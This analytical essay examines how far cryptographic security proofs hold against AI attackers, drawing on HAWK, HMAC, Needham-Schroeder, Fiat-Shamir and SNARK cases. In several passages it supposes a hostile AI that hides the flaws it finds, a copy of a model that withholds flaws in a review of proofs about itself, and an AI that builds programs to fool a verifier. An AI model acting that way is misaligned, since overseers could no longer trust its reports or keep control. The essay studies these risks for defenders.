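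In *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Rogaway (2007), the designer of OCB2, examined how this distinction between existing and being findable causes trouble for the theory itself. A hash function such as SHA-1 turns a message of any length into a string of n bits. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same output, and many protocols are safe only if attackers cannot find one. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits but only 2^n outputs, so some of those strings must collide. Rogaway points out that a program that prints such a pair is short and fast. If a hash function were secure only when no efficient program outputs a collision, every fixed hash function would be insecure.

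Rogaway writes that people actually mean that no such program is "known to man". The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* says that "no human being knows the algorithm, at least so far as we know". It is hard to build a mathematical theory on a claim about what people know. Theorists usually avoid the problem by imagining a large family of hash functions and choosing one at random, so that a pair of messages built into the attacker's program will probably not collide. Rogaway objects that NIST never claimed to have chosen SHA-1 this way.

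He proposes instead to change the form of the theorem. Consider a signature scheme that can sign only n-bit strings. To sign longer messages, the signer hashes each message and signs the hash. Suppose that an attacker A sees signatures on messages of its choice and then forges a signature on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the two messages are a collision. If it has a different hash, A has forged a signature in the original scheme. Rogaway writes out a program C that runs A and outputs the collision, and a program B that runs A and outputs the forgery. He proves that

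success rate of B + success rate of C ≥ success rate of A

If A succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of B and C succeeds at least 5% of the time.

Cryptographers would normally say that if an effective program for breaking the longer scheme exists, then so does an effective program for breaking the original scheme or for finding collisions. That is trivially true here, because an effective program for finding collisions exists anyway. In Rogaway's version, anyone who has the means to break the longer scheme also has the means to find collisions or to break the original scheme. The means can be a sealed device, a large program, or a brain whose owner cannot explain how it works.

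This kind of guarantee holds for as long as nobody knows how to solve the underlying problem. If a signature scheme has an explicit reduction from factoring, and nobody can factor huge numbers for another hundred years, then nobody can forge its signatures during that time.

### What "nobody knows" means for an AI attacker

An AI system might factor huge numbers, or find collisions, before any person can. Rogaway's theorem would still apply, since a system that can forge the signatures can also find collisions or break the original scheme. But people would have less reason to believe that the system cannot do either, because their evidence for a hardness assumption is mainly that able researchers have looked for a fast method and not published one.

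That evidence is stronger the more likely people were to find the method if it existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newly proposed problem has a 20% chance of having a fast solution. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding any such solution, their failure lowers the 20% to about 2%. If they had only a 10% chance, because the solution depends on ideas that people rarely have, it falls only to about 18%. An attacker who has those ideas could still have a good chance of breaking a scheme that people have studied for years.

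However, even an ingenious attacker cannot find a fast method if none exists. If the Diffie–Hellman problem really is hard, it is hard for every attacker. Knowing more than people do also does not reduce the computation an AI system needs for brute force. For a hash function with 256-bit outputs, the standard way to find a collision is to hash about 2^128 messages. A training run of 10^27 operations is only about 2^90, so a system could not have found a collision during training without a better method than brute force.

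Researchers who hold a copy of the AI system can use it as A in Rogaway's reduction and see whether a collision comes out, without understanding how the system works. They can't do this with a human attacker. If they get a collision, they know the hash function is unsafe, but they learn much less if they don't get one, because the system may not have tried.

### The HMAC dispute

A dispute over HMAC, a widely used scheme, was about attackers that exist mathematically but that nobody can build. Like OCB2, HMAC uses a secret key to compute a short tag for a message. It relies on a hash function that processes the message block by block with a smaller function, f.

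In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC. Earlier proofs had assumed that collisions were hard to find, which turned out to be false for some hash functions in use. Bellare instead assumed that the hash's compression function f, when it has a secret key, is practically indistinguishable from a random function, and he proved that the same is then true of NMAC. To estimate how many queries NMAC could withstand, he assumed that the best general attack on f was guessing the key. He concluded that, for messages of up to 2^20 blocks, NMAC was secure for about 2^44 queries with MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1.

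Koblitz and Menezes found a problem with these figures in 2012. Bellare's reduction uses a pair of messages that maximizes a certain probability. Such a pair exists, but finding it is infeasible. The reduction therefore turns an attacker on NMAC into an attacker on f that nobody can construct, so the proof requires f to be safe even from attackers of that kind.

Koblitz and Menezes described a simple attack. Let y0 be the input to f for which the fifth bit of the output is 1 for the largest share of keys. An attacker who knows y0 asks for the output at y0 and guesses that the function is f if the fifth bit is 1 and random otherwise. This does much better than guessing keys, although nobody can feasibly work out y0. Once Koblitz and Menezes allowed for such attackers, Bellare's theorem guaranteed security for at most 2^22 queries (about four million) with MD5 and 2^30 with SHA-1.

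Bellare replied by email that proofs with concrete numbers are "inherently non-uniform", meaning that they allow attackers this kind of built-in advice, and that people had understood this from the start. He and Shafi Goldwasser had earlier written in their lecture notes that a proof covering these stronger attackers is a better result. Koblitz and Menezes, who report the exchange, answer that such a proof also needs a stronger assumption. They are right that this makes the two kinds of theorem impossible to rank. Their calculation weakened the guarantee but gave no one a practical attack, because nobody can compute y0.

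Bellare's approach has an advantage when the attacker may know more than people do. An attacker given unlimited advice, without counting the time needed to compute it, is at least as strong as any AI system with the same computing time, whatever the system learned in training. A theorem about such attackers applies regardless of what anyone knows, but it relies on an assumption that researchers cannot properly test, because they can only try attacks they can construct.

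### A claim of safety against unlimited intelligence

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) claim a formal proof of safety against an AI with "infinite intelligence" that deliberately seeks a catastrophe. In their design, the AI cannot operate a car or other critical system directly. It sends commands to a separate enforcement module, which checks them against human-written rules and replaces any unacceptable command with a safe one. Trusted hardware uses digital signatures to verify that nobody has altered the module or the rules.

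Wang and colleagues assume that the AI and the critical system run on separate devices, and that the AI attacks only through software and networks, which excludes physical attacks. They also assume that people can write adequate rules, which in the proof means that some set of rules makes the module's corrected version of any command acceptable. The conclusion is that every command leaving the module is acceptable, so much of the safety comes from the assumption about rules. The proof mainly adds that the AI cannot replace the module or the rules, provided that the trusted hardware works and the module's code is correct.

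A more basic problem is that one formula in the cryptographic part allows two inputs to have the same hash only if they are identical. This is false, by Rogaway's counting argument. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the text an astronomically small chance of a collision, but that chance applies to inputs chosen without a collision in mind, and their AI would be looking for one. The proof would be more convincing if it assumed only that the AI does not know and cannot find a collision, but that assumption is hard to reconcile with infinite intelligence, which they define to include finding every vulnerability.

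They maintain that even such an AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key. They calculate that finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years if eight billion people each used a 128-core processor. The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out an attacker who relies on computing power. RSA, one of the signature algorithms they suggest, can already be attacked much faster by factoring the public number than by trying every key. Elsewhere they do say that their guarantee depends on established cryptographic assumptions.

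Their experiments also differ greatly from the threat they describe. In one, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes on grids of up to 7 × 7 squares. On the largest grids it succeeded 10% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the module correcting it. Other tests confirmed that the operating system rejected altered files and blocked an unauthorised program. None of the experiments involved an attacker capable of finding a new weakness.

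### How much ingenuity can add

If the description, definitions, assumptions, proof and code are all sound, no attacker within the theorem's limits, however capable, can succeed more often than the theorem allows. A more capable attacker gains only by exploiting a flaw in one of those five. It might notice the missing check in HMQV, send a Bluetooth device a point from the wrong curve, or discover a fast method for a problem that people believed was hard. If such a method exists, the assumption that the problem is hard was already false when the proof appeared, even if nobody knew.

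Apart from the small failure rate that the theorem itself permits, this sets an upper limit on what ingenuity can do:

P(failure) ≤ P(G)

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 30% of the proofs had a gap but only 3% of the systems failed. An attacker that always searched for a gap and always managed to exploit it would break 30% of the systems, and a more ingenious attacker could not break more. The closer an attacker comes to this limit, the more a forecast should rely on how many proofs in the record had gaps rather than on how many schemes human attackers broke.

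## How far the record depends on attackers having been human

Every flaw in the record is there because a researcher studied a proof or protocol, found the flaw and chose to publish it. Few researchers did this, and most of them had other work. An AI system looking for a gap in a proof about itself could spend far more effort, might try ideas that people rarely have, and could keep quiet about what it found. People have probably missed flaws that such a system would find, which is the main reason to think the record underestimates the risk. The size of the underestimate depends on how much faster a machine searches and on who hears about the results.

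### A constant rate of discovery

In the simplest model, a hidden flaw has the same chance of discovery in every year that it stays hidden, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. If half of all flaws come to light within m years, then after t years

share found = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

At the median lag of 7.5 years in Koblitz and Menezes's table, researchers find about 9% of flaws in the first year and 60% within ten years. A searcher ten times as fast finds 60% in the first year. After ten years, the researchers have missed about 40% of the flaws and the faster searcher about one in 10,000.

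The model is crude, mainly because the median comes only from flaws already found. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, with a median of 3 years, and half are hard, with a median of 75 years. After ten years, researchers have found 90% of the easy flaws and 9% of the hard ones. The median lag among these known flaws is less than three years, although the median for all flaws is more than ten. The difference between easy and hard flaws also limits how much a faster searcher helps. In ten years, a searcher ten times as fast finds practically all the easy flaws but only 60% of the hard ones, so about a fifth of all flaws stay hidden.

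A single speed-up factor is also too simple, because a machine might be a thousand times as fast as a person at trying out algebraic identities but no better at noticing that a definition omits something real attackers do. The rate at which any one flaw is likely to be found also changes over time, since each new paper can give later readers a place to start, as happened with HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic's model weakened in 2026.

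### HAWK

HAWK's designers, who include the Leiden mathematician Léo Ducas, introduced it in 2022 as a fast signature scheme that could withstand quantum computers. The signer keeps a matrix B secret and publishes Q, the product of B's transpose and B. If B has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), for example, Q has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). An attacker has to find any matrix that produces Q in this way, such as B itself or the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −1). This is easy for small whole numbers, but the entries in HAWK's matrices are polynomials with hundreds of coefficients. Mathematicians call the task the lattice isomorphism problem, which means recognising a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) from a disguised description.

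In the specification of the HAWK signature scheme, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues give a security reduction from forgery to the one-more short vector problem, in which an attacker sees many short vectors from the lattice and must produce another. In 2024 other researchers used a symmetry of the lattice to solve the original version of this problem, and the designers amended the definition. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, then proved that an attacker who knew one further symmetry could recover the secret key with at most about the square root of the expected work. They did not know whether an attacker could find that symmetry.

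Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, which Anthropic released on 28 July 2026, explains how it works. HAWK's polynomials are sums of powers of a number ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power and turns the secret matrix B into a related matrix, τ(B). The attacker wants V = B^(−1)τ(B), which relates the two matrices. Computing V directly would require B, but V also satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can calculate from the public key. The solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. The attacker searches for the shortest vectors, picks out V with a simple parity test, and uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn it into a working key.

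The work needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces it greatly. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions intended for use, the best proven method had needed searches in 513 dimensions, and the new one needs 257. The estimated work for HAWK-1024 fell from 2^288 to 2^182, which is still far too much to carry out. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, Anthropic says the work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though Straznickas and Weis's own table starts from 2^62. They recovered the keys of two HAWK-256 users they had created, and the official software accepted signatures made with those keys. According to The Hacker News, the attack is expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

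The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing charges. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and found that it worked. Straznickas and Weis describe most of the mathematical discoveries as "AI-assisted" and their own contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the work.

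None of this refuted HAWK's security reduction. Someone with the secret key can forge signatures, so by the reduction they can also solve the one-more short vector problem. The attack shows that this problem is easier than the designers had believed, at least for the lattices HAWK uses. A human researcher did refute a different published claim about HAWK. The specification claimed that HAWK had some extra protections when attackers make up their own public keys. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, showed that it lacked them because the reference software hardly checks such keys, an omission much like the one in HMQV.

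The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement. Doubling its parameters would have restored its strength but made it too inefficient to compete. Their comments in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) suggest that people were close to the same discovery. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and Van Gent thinks that he and Pulles were one modest step away. The article also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, probably referring to Mureau and Pellet-Mary's *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026). Their method, submitted on 30 July, needs searches in at most 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, which improves on 513 but is weaker than the model's 257.

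The AI took 60 hours to find an attack that people had not found in the three and a half years since HAWK's publication, but this doesn't show that it searches hundreds of times as fast as people, because it began by reading literature that already contained most of the attack. In the discovery model, the discovery rate for this flaw had risen steeply by 2026. Anthropic had the attack by June, so its lead over the Bordeaux mathematicians was at least a month, and perhaps not much more. But the person guiding the AI could not have found the attack alone. The number of experts in lattice cryptography has always limited how many people could search a scheme like HAWK, and here $100,000 was enough for a non-specialist to find an attack with the AI's help.

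### Older ciphers and a benchmark

People trust AES mainly because cryptographers have attacked it for a quarter of a century without coming close to breaking it. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds build an enormous table in advance, then look up values calculated from ciphertexts. At one stage the attacker must try 256 possibilities. Mythos Preview removed that stage by finding a fingerprint that is the same for all 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the old one, a difference of eight to ten bits of security.

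The attack is useless in practice because it needs about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted with the same key. Nobody could run the full seven-round attack, but Anthropic's researchers have tested its components and run a complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. The model's first attempts ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to keep urging it to look for something new. It then found the main idea in three days. Two researchers needed almost a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

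The gains seem larger for schemes that people had studied less. Anthropic reports an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, while the best published attack needed 2^98 message pairs. The new attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, although its details are still unpublished. For SHA-1, a hash function that cryptographers have studied for decades, the improvement was less than tenfold. These comparisons are rough, since some count messages and others count computing time. But a proof that an AI system is aligned would probably rest on new definitions and assumptions, and in that respect it would be more like HAWK or LEA than AES.

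Unlike the record, a benchmark has a known number of attempts. CryptanalysisBench, which researchers from Anthropic and four universities released in July 2026, contains 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier, and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the harder one. These figures show that current models can break many schemes, but they are not failure rates for proofs in general, because the tasks are not a random sample of published cryptography.

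People also had money to gain in a contest that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran in 2023 and 2024 to break small versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme that uses error-correcting codes. Each puzzle was numbered by its strength in bits against simple trial and error, and the hardest that anyone had solved by the deadline was number 83. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a method that came out of the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen's experiments with AI models and solved number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The method extends a recent attack by other researchers, who deserve part of the credit, and it works only for unusual parameters that the real scheme does not use.

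### Announcements and rumours in late 2026

Some results have become public since October 2026, and there are rumours of much stronger ones. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which others can check, including the impractical quantum attack on two recent standards. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 cryptographers, concluded that the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who saw the findings in advance, said they seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*.

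Much less is public about the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December. In a statement published by OpenAI, the companies describe them as unrelated to the lattice papers. NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. In the statement, the companies do not name an algorithm, describe a method or indicate how much easier an attack would become. They recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which suggests that the problem lies in older systems such as RSA or elliptic curves, but they have not confirmed this. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* gives the start of 2031 as the American and British authorities' target. The companies would be unlikely to bring forward such a large job for a trivial result.

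The claim that AI has broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys is still a rumour. It spread over the Thanksgiving weekend, and Elon Musk repeated it, saying he had heard it "from a few people". Before the joint statement, Cade Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody had found a practical break. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, supposedly told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". That report comes from The Information, a technology news site, by way of a news agency, and is at most evidence of what he feared.

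### Flaws that nobody publishes

Nobody could add the December weaknesses to a table like Koblitz and Menezes's, because the companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies did tell the US government, so people who can organise repairs know about the weaknesses. With HAWK, Anthropic followed the older custom that produced most of the record. It sent the attack to the designers in June, they helped to verify it, and the public learned of it in July.

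A hostile system that found a flaw would have no reason to tell anyone. It could wait for a good moment to use the flaw, which would remain until defenders found it themselves. Users are in danger for less time if a friendly researcher finds a flaw quickly, but the danger starts earlier if a hostile system does. The lags in the record do not measure how long the first person took to find a flaw.

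In at least one important case, the gap between discovery and publication was about sixteen years. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in the 1970s with advice from the US National Security Agency. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the ciphertexts differ. Differences that turn up more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. Biham and Shamir broke several ciphers this way, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, but DES resisted surprisingly well.

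Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. DES had no security proof, so it isn't part of the record of failed proofs, but its history shows that published attacks can lag far behind what some attackers know. Anyone who designed a cipher in the 1980s using only the open literature was defending it against an incomplete set of attacks. IBM and the NSA used their knowledge to make DES stronger, but a hostile AI system would not do the same for the people trying to control it.

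### The same search in defenders' hands

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic expects designers to review new standards with AI before anyone relies on them, and Saarinen thinks that security will improve because AI "can't find bugs that aren't there". The attack on HAWK supports both views, since it came while the scheme was still a candidate and no one had to replace HAWK in a working product.

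AI can also speed up the checking of arguments. On 25 June 2026, four researchers claimed an attack that would break HAWK in polynomial time, so larger keys would give little extra protection. The claim depended on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a toy size of 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The cause was a faulty assumption. Saarinen published this finding ten days after the original claim and reports that the researchers accepted it (Saarinen, 2026). The errors in Koblitz and Menezes's table lasted for years, although some of the difference must be because the HAWK researchers had openly listed their untested assumptions.

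The discovery model shows how much defenders could gain. Suppose they search for flaws for some time before deployment, and that afterwards they and a hostile system search independently. For a flaw that existed at the start,

chance that the attacker finds it first = share still hidden at deployment × a/(a + d)

where a and d are the attacker's and the defenders' rates of discovery after deployment. If defenders work at the human rate throughout and review the proof for a year, about 91% of flaws are still hidden at deployment. An attacker ten times as fast then finds the flaw first in ten cases out of eleven, and the result is 83%. If defenders also work ten times as fast, the year of review leaves 40% of flaws hidden, the later race is even, and the result is 20%. Five years of such review would bring it down to about 0.5%.

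The formula treats the two searches as independent, but similar searchers tend to find similar flaws. That helps defenders whose model is at least as capable as the attacker and works in a similar way, because they will already have removed most of what the attacker could find. If the attacker has ideas that the defenders' model lacks, the review may remove thousands of flaws and still miss the ones the attacker could exploit.

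Defenders also need time to understand the results and act on them. Anthropic's researchers spent far longer checking the AES attack than the model spent finding its main idea. Machine-checked proofs could shorten this work, although the programs that check them, such as Rocq and Lean, have had bugs. A repair can also come too late, because a new encryption system protects only future messages. An eavesdropper who has already copied older messages can decrypt them once a weakness is known.

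When defenders look for flaws in a proof about an AI system, their most capable reviewer may be a copy of the system itself. If the copy honestly reports every flaw it finds, the defenders have a reviewer as capable as the attacker they fear. But a hostile copy can withhold the flaws it intends to exploit, and an older or weaker model that the defenders trust more may be unable to find them.

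## Proof systems in which the party being checked is the attacker

The attacker is an outsider in encryption and signatures, but not in all of cryptography. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have also studied how to check a claim from a party that may be lying and may be far more capable than the checker. A hostile AI system reviewing a proof about itself would be such a party. An older protocol shows what can go wrong when designers guard against outsiders but overlook the participants.

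### An intruder with an account

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users of a network confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key, like the receiver in ElGamal. As *Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* sets out, the core of the protocol is three messages, in which N_A and N_B are random numbers that Alice and Bob make up for the occasion:

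1. Alice sends Bob N_A and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends Alice N_A and N_B, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Bob N_B, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when N_A comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when he receives N_B. Needham and Schroeder had allowed for an intruder who could intercept, alter and replay messages. But the logic that Needham published with Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi in 1989, for analysing protocols like this one, did not cover dishonest participants.

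*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) considers an intruder, Ivan, who is also an ordinary user of the network, so other users may start sessions with him. Alice opens a session with Ivan and sends him a number, N_A, encrypted with his key. Ivan decrypts it, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob in Alice's name. Bob replies with N_A and a number of his own, N_B, encrypted with Alice's key. Ivan cannot read this reply, but he forwards it to Alice, who is expecting a message of this form from him. She decrypts it and sends N_B to Ivan, encrypted with his key. Ivan now has both numbers and can finish the session with Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can tell it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

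Lowe fixed the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice thinks she is talking to Ivan, so she would notice the wrong name and stop.

The flaw had lasted 17 years, three years longer than the one in OCB2. Ivan succeeds because his position leads Alice to decrypt a message for him, so he needs no special talent and doesn't have to break any encryption. The protocol never had a security proof in the modern sense, so this was not a failed proof. But a theorem that covered only honest participants could have been correct without ruling out the attack.

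### Checking an answer without trusting its source

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A prover claims that some statement is true, and a verifier with limited computing time tests the claim by sending questions that depend on random coin tosses. The verifier then accepts or rejects. An interactive proof has two properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules will convince the verifier with high probability.
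- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small stated probability, whatever strategy it uses.

Soundness is a security guarantee in which the prover is the adversary, so nobody has to estimate how likely the prover is to cheat. In the notation used earlier, the designers assume that P(S given G) is 1.

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, had already described a check of this kind for matrix multiplication in 1977. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a prover claims it is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier picks a column r of random bits, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If r is (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15) and A times that is (41, 93), but C times r is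 (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it exactly when the second bit of r is 1, which happens half the time.

The same holds for matrices of any size. If an entry in C is wrong, at most one of the two values of the bit of r that multiplies it can make the errors in that row cancel, whatever the other bits are. Each test therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent tests all miss it with probability at most 2^−20, about one in a million.

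This bound does not depend on the prover's intelligence or computing power, or on any unproved assumption. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, twenty tests take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications, less than a hundredth of the roughly 10^12 needed to multiply the matrices by the ordinary method.

However, the prover must fix its answer before it learns r. A prover that knew r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass the test. If the matrices have more than twenty columns, a prover that knows all twenty test columns in advance can always construct a wrong answer that passes every test.

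### Weak verifiers and unlimited provers

With more time, the verifier could have done the matrix multiplication alone. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that interactive proofs also work for problems that seem far beyond the verifier. His theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check through an interactive proof in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding which player can force a win in a board game, if the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the board.

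The main technique, called sum-check, lets a prover demonstrate the value of a sum that is too long for the verifier to add up. For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and sum g over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 4, but the prover claims 5. The verifier asks for the formula in x alone that results from adding g(x, 0) and g(x, 1). The true formula is 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends a false formula whose values add up to 5, such as 1 + 3x.

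The verifier now picks a random number r between 0 and 100 and replaces x with it. The prover must show that g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) equals 1 + 3r. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two agree only at r = 1. For any other r, the prover must defend another false claim, now with only y left. After one more round, the verifier calculates g at a single random point and compares the result with the prover's claimed value. The verifier accepts the original false claim with probability at most 2/101, and real protocols use much larger numbers than 101. With thirty variables, the sum would have about a billion terms, but the verifier would need only thirty rounds.

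As with Freivalds's check, this protocol works only if the prover doesn't know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that r would be 10, it could send the formula 59 + 89x. This formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 modulo 101, and its value at 10 is 40, the same as the true formula's. Every later claim would then be true, so the verifier would accept a false total.

Shamir's theorem shows that a large difference in capability does not by itself prevent reliable checking. But the honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computation, and the theorem applies only to questions that someone has stated exactly.

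### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the random numbers, so it is inconvenient when thousands of people need to check the same claim at different times. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested that the prover instead hash the statement and everything it has sent so far, and use the result as the verifier's next challenge. Anyone can later repeat the hashing and check the finished proof. The prover should be unable to choose a message that suits its challenge, because any change to the message also changes the hash, and therefore the challenge.

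The method is sound in the random oracle model, the idealisation also used in the RSA-OAEP proof, as long as the prover can compute only a limited number of hashes. But a real hash function is a fixed program, and implementers can also apply it wrongly. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the "Frozen Heart" flaws, in which developers left something out of the hash. If they leave out part of the statement, for example, a prover can fix the challenge first and then pick a false statement to match. Chaliasos and colleagues blame these flaws on incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems.

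*How to Prove False Statements*, published in 2025 by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes a more fundamental attack. It applies to a standard proof system, based on the GKR protocol, whose statements have the form "this program produces this output". Here the developers hash everything they should, but the prover may choose the program, and the attack uses one that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash itself. The program can then compute the prover's challenge in advance and make the true and false values agree at that one point, much as 59 + 89x does when r is 10. The verifier then accepts a proof of a false statement. An attacker can build such a program for any hash function.

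They also showed how to take any program and any desired output, and build a second program that behaves identically to the first but comes with a proof, which the system accepts, that it gives the desired output. So two programs can do the same job even though only one is safe to use in this proof system. Some versions of the attack work even if the program does not depend on the choice of hash function, but they are less practical or need extra assumptions.

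Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the paper exciting in theory but doubts that it will lead to breaks of real systems, because it covers only highly contrived situations so far. That doubt seems reasonable for a payment system whose developers wrote the program themselves. It is less reassuring under a plan like Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which AI systems write both the software and the proofs about it, because a hostile AI could create such a situation on purpose. The attack does not affect the original interactive version of the protocol, so designers who want to check one AI system's claim can use that version and choose their own random numbers after the system has answered.

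### What went wrong in deployed systems

The best-tested proofs of this kind are SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). Blockchain companies use them to protect large sums of money, so people have good reason to look for false proofs that pass the check. SNARKs are short, quick to check and usually made with the Fiat–Shamir method or with secret random numbers from a one-off setup. The word "argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, so a SNARK, unlike Freivalds's check, depends on assumptions that a very capable prover might overturn.

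Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom and how much. The payer attaches a SNARK to show that the transaction creates no new money. Zcash launched in 2016 with a proof system from a 2014 paper. According to Electric Coin Company (2019), Zcash's developer, its cryptographer Ariel Gabizon discovered on 1 March 2018 that the paper's setup procedure produced values that an honest prover did not need. A dishonest prover could use them to turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, and so create unlimited counterfeit coins. The software given to users left these values out, but they were in the public transcript of the ceremony that generated the system's parameters.

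The company took down the transcript, claimed to have deleted it by accident, and fixed the flaw in a planned upgrade that October. Until then, only four people at the company knew about the flaw. The company found no sign that anyone had used it.

The 2014 scheme had no security proof of its own. Its designers relied mainly on a proof for a similar scheme, a kind of reasoning that Goldreich rejects and Koblitz and Menezes are more willing to accept. A Zcash team tried to write the missing proof in a 2017 paper but did not notice the flaw. Gabizon found it the night before he was due to present that paper at a workshop.

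Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from six years of audit reports, disclosures and bug trackers. They sorted them by the part of the system in which they occurred:

| Part of the system | Vulnerabilities | Of these, how many break soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit (the statement, written as equations) | 99 | 94 |
| Backend (the code that makes and checks proofs) | 23 | 17 |
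| Integration (the application around the proof system) | 13 | 11 |
| Frontend (the compiler that prepares the equations) | 6 | 2 |

Of the 99 circuit errors, 95 were missing constraints. For example, to require that a number X is not zero, a developer can ask the prover to supply its inverse H and then check that X times H is 1. If the developer writes the instruction that calculates H but forgets the check, ordinary tests still pass because an honest prover's software works normally, but a dishonest prover can supply any H. The most common causes were mistakes in translating ordinary program logic into equations (34 cases) and failure to restrict the inputs (25).

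The audit reports also give a total, which the record of failed proofs lacks. Chaliasos and colleagues examined 107 reports, of which 75 (70%) described vulnerabilities specific to SNARKs. This figure is only a rough guide to P(G), because it covers only audits that someone chose to commission and publish, and many of the bugs had no demonstrated exploit. Still, it suggests that systems built on sound mathematics often contain gaps when they reach an auditor.

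An audit does not find every gap. In May 2022 Zcash introduced Orchard, a new system for private payments. On 29 May 2026 the security engineer Taylor Hornby found that its circuit was missing a constraint, so a prover could feed false inputs into a multiplication and still pass the check. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Hornby had been looking for such flaws since April, and found this one a day after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, which he was using to review the circuit. With the model's help he wrote a complete exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

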